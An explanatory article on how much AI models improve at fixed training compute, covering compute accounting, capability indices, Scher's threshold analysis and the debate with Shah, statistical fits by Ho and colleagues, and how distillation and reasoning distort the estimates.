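# Do AI systems improve at fixed compute over time, and how much of the improvement comes from distillation?

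## What does it mean for AI to improve at fixed compute?

Training a modern AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the total is called its training compute. For more than a decade, increasing training compute has been the dependable way to get a better model. But the same amount of compute now produces a better model than it used to. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about the same training compute for GPT-3, released in 2020, as for gpt-oss-20b, a small language model released in 2025. The newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects.

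Software progress includes every source of improvement at fixed compute: better model designs and training procedures, better data, or help from another model. Strictly speaking, algorithmic progress covers only the designs and procedures. Much of the literature, including Epoch AI's work, uses "algorithmic progress" for all of these, though Epoch AI acknowledges that the term is "probably a bit of a misnomer".

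### Counting the arithmetic

The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or one multiplication. A language model consists mostly of parameters (also called weights), which are numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the usual estimate of training compute C is

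C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the derivation. In the forward pass, the model produces its prediction. For every token, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight, or 2N for a model with N weights. The backward pass works out how each weight should change. It takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, because the computer needs gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs, as explained in *CWM* (2025), a technical report on an open coding model. Together the two passes take 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

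For a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, C ≈ 6 × 10¹⁰ × 1.67 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 32 years to do this, and a thousand such machines would take about 12 days.

Halving a model's size and doubling its training data leaves training compute unchanged, so "fixed compute" doesn't determine the split between model size (N) and data (D). Changing that split requires no new architecture, but it can reduce the compute needed for a given result. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that moving from the split Kaplan's group recommended to the one Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022 cuts that compute by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time.

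The 6ND rule is an approximation that omits the computation for attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. That computation grows with the length of the passage. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it adds about 2% to the rule's total for a model of width 4,096 (the number of values that represent each token) reading passages of 1,024 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, it would add 2.7 times the rule's total. Researchers still use the rule because errors of a few per cent hardly matter when the models they compare differ by factors of ten or a thousand. A more important limit is that the rule covers only one training run, so it excludes abandoned experiments and any computation used to make the training data.

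### Measuring capability

Prediction loss is the measure closest to the training process. A language model assigns a probability to every next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred, so lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of training compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute, used efficiently, lowers the loss by about 11%.

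Loss changes smoothly and works even for tiny models, so it is the natural choice for experiments. But its value depends on the text and on how the text is split into tokens, and nobody uses a model for its loss. Loss is also a poor measure of improvements developers make after the main training run. When Ho and colleagues measured progress by loss, they set aside these "post-training" improvements, such as better fine-tuning and prompting a model to reason in steps.

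Benchmarks are closer to what people care about. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, usually the percentage a model gets right. But each one can only distinguish models within a limited range of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-2, which was much better than the original GPT, though both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. At the high end, Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which their scores no longer reflect further improvement.

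The estimated contribution of software also depends on the performance threshold chosen. If the threshold is easy, early models can reach it with modestly more compute, so software seems to have contributed little. Epoch AI points out, in a discussion of image-recognition models, that early models might never reach a hard threshold at any realistic scale, in which case software seems to account for nearly all of the improvement.

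Composite indices try to get round the floors and ceilings by combining many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 of them. Its statistical core, from the Rosetta Stone paper, is a single equation:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model three units above it should score 95%, which leaves little room to improve. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, a computer can solve for all the capabilities and difficulties together. This puts models on one scale even if they never took the same benchmark.

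The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute. If the index were built on the assumption that capability rises with compute, it could not be used to measure how much of the rise came from something else.

The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, with no maximum, and intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The index shares the weaknesses of the tests it combines, including that developers tune their models to well-known tests. It also combines all skills into one number, so a specialised model can score low despite being excellent at its specialty.

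The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, is simpler. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine evaluations, with knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each making up a quarter of the score, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The index is much better for comparing models on sale in the same month than models released years apart, because the company changes the evaluations as models improve. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model architectures, warns that scores from different versions may differ because the tests changed, and that we can't tell from a gap between two scores which design choice caused it. The second warning applies to every measure in this section.

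### One shift, two readings

Put capability on the vertical axis of a graph and training compute on the horizontal, with the horizontal axis logarithmic, so that each equal step to the right multiplies compute by ten. Models built by the same method at different sizes fall roughly on a rising straight line, at least if the measure is something like the ECI. (Percentage scores bend at both ends.)

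If a developer finds a better method, such as a better way of filtering training data, the whole line shifts to the left. Reaching a given level of capability then takes less compute, and a given amount of compute yields more capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect. Both describe the same shift, and the slope of the line is enough to convert one into the other.

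The Rosetta Stone paper (Ho et al.) models capability as k × ln(compute) + b, where k is the slope and better methods raise b. Among frontier models that were not distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year, on a scale where GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 apart. So at fixed compute, a year of software progress raised capability by roughly half the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Dividing 0.297 by the slope, 0.168, and taking the exponential shows that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

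These figures are uncertain because the slope appears in an exponent, so small changes in it can greatly change the estimated compute saving. If the rise stays at 0.297 but the slope is 0.20, which the same team estimated from Meta's Llama 2 models, the saving falls from sixfold to about fourfold. With a slope of 0.12, their estimate from Llama 3.1, it rises to twelvefold. The same improvement at fixed compute can therefore imply compute savings that differ by a factor of three.

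The **compute efficiency gain** is the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. If an older reference method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some capability and a newer method needs 10²⁴, the gain is 10. **Effective compute** is actual training compute multiplied by this gain. The newer model used 10²⁴ FLOP, but its effective compute is 10²⁵, the amount the reference method would have needed to match it. If the developer then quadruples training compute to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, effective compute rises to 4 × 10²⁵. That is 40 times the effective compute of the reference method at 10²⁴ FLOP, with a factor of 4 from more compute and a factor of 10 from software.

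All this assumes that the old and new lines are parallel, which they may not be. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical case of a method that multiplies compute efficiency by 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by 1,000 at 10²⁵. A scale-dependent method like this has no single compute efficiency gain, so how much models improve at fixed compute depends on the level at which compute is fixed. A group that stayed at 10¹⁵ FLOP would get only the factor of 2 from that method.

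Researchers mostly infer the size of the shift rather than observe it directly. They take the total improvement, subtract what the growth in compute should have produced, and credit software with the remainder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that economists cannot trace to more capital or labour and so attribute to technology. The remainder includes the effect of anything researchers fail to count. If they leave out some of the compute behind a model, they will count that compute's effect as software progress.

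### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses the term in this sense. Frontier progress is the rise in the best capability any model has reached, counting only gains from software, not from bigger budgets.

The fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability can differ greatly from the contribution of better algorithms at the frontier. The two would match if every developer used the same method and the lines plotting capability against compute were parallel. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed to reach modest levels of capability fell by factors of up to 8,000 over its sample period. Over the same period, progress at the frontier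 came mainly from a nearly 5,000-fold increase in training compute, while the algorithmic improvements that developers shared contributed a factor of only 7.5. It is therefore a serious mistake to quote the 8,000 as the speed at which software is advancing AI.

### Running costs, prices and the missing teacher

Training compute is also distinct from inference compute, the computation used to run a model after training. Inference takes only the forward pass, about 2N FLOP per token, or 2 × 10¹⁰ for the 10-billion-parameter example. Total inference compute exceeds training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, or about 50 trillion in this example. Reasoning models use more inference compute on each question because they generate long chains of intermediate text before they answer. A higher score at equal training compute may therefore reflect more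 computation during the test.

Price is a third quantity. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that near-frontier intelligence had become two to three times cheaper in eight days. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index, at $1.04 per task against $2.75. A price drop over eight days of competing product launches does not show a research trend. Prices also depend on profit margins and hardware costs, and these are prices for running models, not training them.

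Different quantities can improve at similar rates, which makes them easy to confuse. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known estimates, in which requirements halve every 8, 6 and 7½ months, and argues that their agreement is a coincidence. Two of the estimates are for training, and the other is for the cost of inference, whose decline the essay attributes mostly to distillation.

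Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually larger, model, the teacher. The student can then reach a given capability with much less training compute than it would need with ordinary data. Epoch AI notes that researchers typically count only the student's training compute, so the teacher's contribution shows up as a large efficiency gain. Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has written or rewritten, raises the same problem when a stronger model produces it for a weaker one. With distillation, the two readings of the shift are also no longer equivalent. If the largest model anyone has trained used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can make that model's abilities available with less compute, but, according to Epoch AI, it does not let anyone train a better model with 10²⁵ FLOP. For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from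 their data before estimating the sixfold figure. This exclusion is only as reliable as outsiders' ability to identify distilled models.

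## Do newer models match older ones with less training compute?

The simplest test is to take an old model's result and find the least training compute that achieves it today. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of its test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. By 2019, the compute needed to train a network from scratch to that level had fallen by a factor of 44.

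That means the training compute needed halved every 16 months, a compute efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year. Moore's law, the long-running trend of improvement in computer chips, would have made hardware 11 times more efficient over the same seven years, and the two gains multiply.

Each network's training compute equals the number of operations per image, times the number of images in the training set, times the number of passes through the set. Newer networks differ widely in how much they changed the number of passes and the compute per pass. GoogleNet needed 11 times fewer passes than AlexNet, but each pass took more than twice as much compute, so it used 4.3 times less compute overall. EfficientNet-b0, which held the record in 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet, with half the compute per pass.

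This evidence is unusually clean because all the networks faced the same test and learned from labelled photographs rather than from a teacher model. But the measured gain still depends on small choices. AlexNet trained for 90 passes but had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62, and if its training had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have reported a 30-fold gain. They also changed how quickly the size of each training adjustment shrinks over time, which often raised a network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four without meaningfully changing its final accuracy. They credit part of the gain to architecture search, in which a computer tries out many network designs, but their formula counts only the compute used to train the winning design, not the compute used in the search.

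### One pair of language models

Retraining large language models to an old standard would cost far more, so much of the evidence comes from comparing models as their developers released them. GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b are easy to compare because they used about the same amount of training compute. Epoch AI converted the newer model's higher MMLU score into a compute saving, using the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. (Pre-training is the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text.) This gave an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year, which compounds to a saving of between 32-fold and about 3,000-fold over the five years between the two releases.

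Some details in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) complicate the comparison with GPT-3. gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, and its MMLU score rises from 80.4% at the lowest reasoning effort to 85.3% at the highest. OpenAI trained it on text focused on science, coding and general knowledge, which is close to what MMLU tests. OpenAI also reports training compute in chip-hours, not FLOP, so the match with GPT-3's training compute is an estimate.

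The biggest uncertainty is whether gpt-oss-20b had a teacher model. OpenAI doesn't say. It describes the training data only as trillions of tokens of text, and the later training as similar to that of o3, one of its own reasoning models. OpenAI had far stronger models to help with training in 2025 than in 2020, and some of the 2× to 5× gain may come from them.

Models trained without distillation can also differ widely in compute efficiency. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three model families, Gopher (2021), Cerebras-GPT (2023) and Pythia (2023), whose developers, it says, did not use distillation. It estimates that the compute needed to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, differs more than tenfold among them. The comparison uses only one benchmark, and the gap may reflect differences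 between developers more than progress over time.

### Fitting lines through many models

With more models, a researcher can pick out those that reached a given level of capability with successively less compute and fit a line through them. Ho and colleagues tried this in an appendix to their Rosetta Stone paper. They treated models as equally capable if they fell within a band 0.3 units wide on the capability scale where GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are 0.56 apart. Starting from the first model in the band with known training compute, they kept each later model that had used less compute than all the models before it. If at least three models remained, they fitted a line.

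Across ten bands, the compute requirement fell 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. The two largest declines, 400× and 300×, come from bands that share two-thirds of their range, so they are barely independent. In the two bands containing the most capable models, the requirement fell 2× a year.

The width of the bands is itself a problem. In the team's main statistical model, 0.3 units is about a year of software progress, or a sixfold difference in compute, so a model at the bottom of a band can look much more efficient than one at the top merely because it is less capable.

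Ho and colleagues also measured how much capability rose at fixed compute. For each of 19 reference amounts of training compute, from about 10²³ to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they grouped the models within a factor of √2 of that amount and tracked the group's best capability over time. Capability rose by between 0.1 and 1.6 units a year, with a median of around 0.4, or about 70% of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. By the main model's slope, 0.4 units corresponds to roughly 11 times the compute, close to the 10× median from the capability bands. But both medians come from the same collection of models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from separate data.

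In both exercises, each point on a line is a new record, so the lines can only slope one way. The evidence for progress is their steepness, which is hard to estimate from a handful of points. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that were the monthly rate of progress, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. They call the method "quite unreliable" and prefer their statistical estimate.

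### Scher's thresholds

Aaron Scher disagreed with that preference in a December 2025 analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. He pointed out that the statistical estimate depended on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama series, whereas drawing lines uses many more.

Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which was then an average of ten benchmarks. He set thresholds at every fifth point on the index, from 5 to 65. At each threshold, he kept only the models that reached that score with less training compute than every earlier model that had reached it. He then plotted the logarithm of compute against release date and fitted a straight line. On a base-10 scale, a drop of one unit a year means the compute needed falls tenfold each year. A model counts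 toward every threshold it reaches or exceeds, so a high-scoring model trained with little compute can set a record at several of them.

| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period covered | Annual fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× |
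| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6× |

The line for 65 would have had only one model on it, so it has no slope. Scher combined the other twelve slopes into a single rate in two ways. The median is 16× a year, or a halving every 2.9 months. He also took a weighted mean, using his own judgement of each line to set the weights and giving zero weight to lines from 50 upwards. This gives 57× a year, which he rounds to 60×, or a halving every two months.

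Most of the difference between 16× and 60× comes from one row, the threshold of 45. Without it, the weighted mean of the slopes falls to about 25×, while the median hardly changes. The line at 45 covers less than seven months, during which compute drops about 300-fold. Extrapolating that rate to a full year gives the figure of 30,000× per year.

The longer lines are steadier. Those for thresholds of 15 and 20 each span more than two years and at least six models, and they fall by 11× and 9× a year. Even these rates need care, because all four of the lowest lines start with the original GPT-4. It scored 21.5, far above the thresholds of 5 and 10. Weaker models trained with less compute existed before it, but they lack either a compute estimate or an index score. The lowest lines therefore probably start too high and fall too fast. The threshold of 20 is closest to GPT-4's score, and its 9×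 a year is arguably the best-supported rate in the table.

### The argument with Shah

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, thought the results depended heavily on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both are reputed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, a later model's ability to match them with less compute mostly reflects their inefficiency. Shah wanted separate figures for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

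Scher had already tested how much individual models affected the slope. At each threshold, he removed one model at a time from the line, worked out which models would have held the records without it, and fitted the line again. Llama 3.1-405B was on the line only at the threshold of 25, and even there it was not the most influential model. Without Grok 3, the slope at 45 was still about 3.5 orders of magnitude a year, or more than 3,000×. When he then dropped both models and repeated the whole analysis, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×.

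Shah accepted that his claim about the two models was wrong. He added that the mean still fell a lot considering that the change removed only two data points, and that the fall probably came from Grok 3 alone, which is a reason to prefer the median.

In the leave-one-out test, the estimated rate varies much more at some thresholds than at others. At a threshold of 20, it stays between 8× and 33× a year whichever model is removed. At 10, where the line has only three models, it ranges from 1.2× to 10 million× a year. The test also removes only one model at a time, so it won't reveal the error from distillation if many of the small, recent models score well because they were trained on larger models' outputs.

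Shah also doubted any method that gives 2× at one threshold and 30,000× at another, and that is so sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter. One such choice is which compute estimates to include. Scher's main analysis used only those that Epoch AI rates as confident or likely. When he included the rest, such as the estimate for Grok 4, the rate at the threshold of 50 was above 10¹⁶ a year and the median rose to 70×. With only the confident estimates, the median was 13×. The median is therefore less sensitive than the mean to the choice of estimates, but it still depends on it.

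Scher doesn't put much faith in the exact numbers either. He estimates about 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×. He used to believe in 3×, a figure based on pre-training alone, but raised his estimate because nearly every line in the table is steeper than that. Shah largely agrees. He thinks 16× to 26× is a reasonable, if perhaps slightly high, estimate of how fast the training compute needed to reach a benchmark score falls each year, and that 3× is too low for catch-up progress. They still disagree about how much of the benchmark figure counts as real progress.

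### Errors in the compute figures

Random errors in compute estimates bias a trend line drawn through record lows. A model whose compute is underestimated is likely to set a record, while one whose compute is overestimated usually doesn't affect the line, so the errors don't roughly cancel out as they do in many analyses. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year, which he traced to a couple of mistaken database entries and corrected, but ordinary noise is harder to find and fix.

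An overestimate of compute does matter if it is for the first model on a line, and so does leaving out a model that would have come first. OpenAI's o1 came out before Grok 3, reached a similar level and plausibly used less compute, but Scher had no good compute estimate for it, so the line at 45 starts with Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week later with an estimated compute far below Grok 3's, and software can't plausibly have improved that much in a week.

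The figures also leave out most of the compute for post-training. Epoch AI aims to count both pre-training and post-training compute, but developers rarely publish the latter. Scher thinks the missing compute is below 10% for the great majority of his models. That is a safe assumption for older models, since pre-training typically took 100 times as much compute as post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

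Reasoning models are raising post-training's share of total training compute. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the reinforcement learning that taught it to reason took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. But even if post-training used as much compute as pre-training, leaving it out would understate the total by only a factor of two. That can't explain a gain of 16× a year, though correcting for it would noticeably shrink the gain measured between two models released a few months apart.

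### Reasoning and test preparation

A bigger distortion comes from the computation reasoning models use when they answer. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Epoch AI believes o1 was GPT-4o with a small amount of extra training, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

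Part of such a gain comes from better training and part from letting the model write for longer before it answers. The effect of writing for longer can be large. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b, with the same training compute, scores 42% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition at low reasoning effort and 92% at high effort. Scher scored every reasoning model at its highest effort.

At the threshold of 20, compute fell about 150-fold in 28 months, or 9× a year, as the table shows. If the latest models at that threshold are reasoning models, and reasoning brought a single tenfold saving, the other improvements would amount to a factor of 15, or about 3× a year. This rough estimate is close to the older figure that Scher set out to revise.

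But this can't be the whole explanation. The lines at 35 and 40 begin on the day DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in January 2025, so they probably compare reasoning models with one another. They still show 26× and 16×, although over less than eight months.

Whether to count reasoning as progress depends on the purpose. Shah found training compute useful as a proxy for the cost of getting a result, which it no longer is with reasoning models. Scher mainly wants to know whether someone with limited means could obtain a dangerous capability. He thinks running costs are minor for that purpose, and cites a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah replies that running costs do matter for the most demanding work that people currently pay for. Running costs also vary a lot between models of similar ability. Artificial Analysis (2025) found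 that gpt-oss-120b, the larger counterpart of gpt-oss-20b, completed the Intelligence Index with 21 million tokens, a quarter of what OpenAI's o4-mini needed.

Newer models may also be better prepared for the tests. Developers can train for well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data over time, so a recent small model may match an old large one on the index and still be less useful. To look for signs of this, Ho and colleagues split benchmarks from 2024 onwards by whether major developers had published scores on them, and estimated every model's capability from each set. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers had reported, but random splits produced differences of similar size, so this isn't statistically significant.

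That is mildly reassuring at best, because 0.12 units is nearly five months of progress at the roughly 0.3 units a year that the team attributes to software. The test also averages over models, so it could miss newer models being more heavily tuned than older ones, which is what would create a false trend.

The choice of benchmarks can bias the comparison even without any tuning. Scher acknowledges that the Intelligence Index gave a lot of weight to tasks in which a model uses software tools, and that almost nobody trained models for this two years earlier. GPT-4 was therefore tested on tasks it had not been trained to do. He thinks the index is the right test of how efficiently developers can supply what users want now, but it exaggerates how much less compute is needed to reproduce GPT-4.

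### Two forecasts for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, reached 65.9 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the lowest training compute of any model to reach 65 would be around 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentyfold reduction, with an 80% range from 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. Taking Scher's data as given, Shah forecast about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thirteenfold reduction, with a range from 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴.

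The forecasts are close, and Shah's whole range lies inside Scher's, so the outcome could hardly have decided the argument. Shah also said that this target would tend to overstate what he regards as catch-up progress, so even a correct forecast wouldn't mean that he thought software had improved thirteenfold.

The date has now passed, but the current leaderboard can't settle the matter because Artificial Analysis has since replaced the ten benchmarks with its current nine. In August 2026 it listed gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort with an estimated score of 10. On the scale that Scher used, that would place the model just above GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2022 model that scored 8.3, and at less than half the score of the original GPT-4. This is implausible for a model that gets 80% on MMLU at the same setting. The new scale is evidently much harsher, so a model that scores below 65 on it might have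 easily passed 65 on the old one.

A proper answer would require someone to run the ten old benchmarks on recent small models and find credible training compute figures for those that pass. A quicker substitute would be to find the model that matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the current index with the least training compute, although the new tests measure a different mix of skills. Until someone does one or the other, both forecasts remain unresolved. Both allow distilled models, so even in a clear success, distillation could account for much of the reduction in compute.

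## What do statistical models say about the rate of progress?

A statistical model can estimate the rate of progress by fitting an equation that relates capability to compute and release date, using data from every AI model at once. The rate is the improvement per year at fixed compute, divided by the improvement that comes with more compute. By contrast, a line through record-setting AI models uses only a handful of them, and its slope depends on the chosen target score.

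### Image recognition

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, developed this approach because their estimates varied so much with the fixed accuracy target they chose. On ImageNet, counting only a network's first guess, the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84%, and every 20 days for 88%.

Their equation, with the fitted values filled in, is

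accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. C is effective compute and D is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. Because the equation multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either keeps accuracy low. Compute and images are measured in multiples of what AlexNet used, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The equation then gives AlexNet an accuracy of 61%, close to the 63% it achieved.

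The first two coefficients in C give the rate of progress. A year adds 0.159 to C, and doubling compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. About eight months of progress (0.107 / 0.159 of a year) therefore adds as much as doubling compute. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to random resamples of their data, the doubling time averaged 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 25 months. The yearly gain in D is too small to distinguish from zero, which suggests that newer networks made better use of compute but not of images.

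The interval is wide because the dataset was small, and quite different sets of coefficients fitted it about equally well. The dataset also had too few networks from the early years to estimate how the rate changed over time, so the pair assumed it was constant. As *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) explains, fitted equations in general have the advantage of averaging over all possible thresholds, but they need a lot of data and rely on a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

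The same equation can divide the credit for an improvement between algorithms, compute and data, but the credit each one gets depends on the order in which you upgrade them. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore averaged each one's credit over every possible order, which gives what game theorists call its Shapley value. Algorithms accounted for 25% to 70% of the gain, depending on which two networks were compared, and mattered more in the early years.

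### Language models from 2012 to 2023

For language models, Ho and colleagues started in their 2024 paper from the scaling law that Hoffmann's group had published two years earlier:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the prediction loss. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because the next word can't always be predicted. The second term is the error from having too few parameters (N), and the third is the error from having too little training text (D). The exponents α and β determine how quickly those errors shrink as the model and the dataset grow.

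As it stands, the law has no place for progress. Ho and colleagues added it by replacing N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially:

effective N = N × e^(g₁t) and effective D = D × e^(g₂t)

where t is the number of years since a reference date. If g₂ were 0.7, for example, a given amount of text would be worth about twice as much each year, because e^0.7 ≈ 2. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g₁ + g₂, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (g₁ + g₂) years.

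The team collected results for more than 400 models on three standard text datasets, the Penn Treebank and two drawn from Wikipedia. About 231 of the models had all the data the equation needs. They date from 2012 to 2023 and span more than eight orders of magnitude in training compute. The team then tried around 90 versions of the equation, testing each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in loss among the left-out models. It omits E, which the team couldn't estimate reliably from the data, but including E hardly changed the estimated rate of progress.

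In this version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten best versions gave a similar central figure, 7.8 months, but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of equation.

The team extrapolated that software progress over the nine years from 2014 was equivalent to multiplying compute by 22,000, though they did not observe a saving of even 10,000× anywhere in the data. Actual compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. Using Shapley values, they attributed 60–95% of the improvement in loss to more compute and 5–40% to algorithms. The largest single advance they measured was the transformer, the design behind most current language models. It was equivalent to multiplying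 compute by 7.2 (with an interval from 3.3 to 46), or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

"Algorithms" here includes better training text, because the equation doesn't separate the effect of a better dataset from that of a better way of learning from it. The division between N and D is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the progress in the fit came from more efficient use of data, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved it to parameters. The estimate of the overall rate was much more stable.

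A harder problem is separating the effects of compute and methods, because compute grew as methods improved. Later models tend to be both bigger and better designed, so the data contain few cases that would help, such as a huge model built with old methods. If an equation slightly underestimates the effect of compute, it will overestimate how much methods improved over time.

### A slope from twelve Llama models

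The Rosetta Stone paper models capability as k × ln(compute) + b, and deals with this problem by estimating k separately. Ho and colleagues used only models that shared a training recipe, so differences in method couldn't distort the slope, k. Their figure of 0.168 is the average for the three families with enough data, which were Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each.

The sixfold saving is based on b, the part of each model's capability that remains after subtracting k × ln(compute). At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 units a year.

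The choice of k therefore affects the rise in b too. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year in the same data. Suppose that frontier compute grew 4.5-fold a year, which is roughly what the team's central figures imply. The natural logarithm of 4.5 is 1.5, so compute explains 1.5 × k of the yearly rise, and the remainder goes to b. Dividing that remainder by k and taking the exponential gives the saving:

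| Slope k | Rise explained by compute | Rise left for b | Annual compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 0.18 | 0.37 | 22× |
| 0.168 (average of the three families) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 6× |
| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.5× |
| 0.22 (all models together) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 2.7× |

An error in k affects the estimated saving in two ways. If k is too low, the calculation attributes too little progress to compute, so b appears to rise faster, and each unit of b also converts into a larger compute saving. A slope of 0.12 therefore gives a 22-fold saving here, rather than the twelvefold saving that would follow if the rise in b stayed at 0.297. The simple calculation comes close to the team's own results, which are 20× a year with the Llama 3.1 slope (interval 7× to 50×) and 4× a year with the Llama 2 slope (1× to 10×).

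Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the low Llama 3.1 slope, which is estimated from four models, but found no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, k would average 0.19, and the calculation above would give 4× a year instead of 6×.

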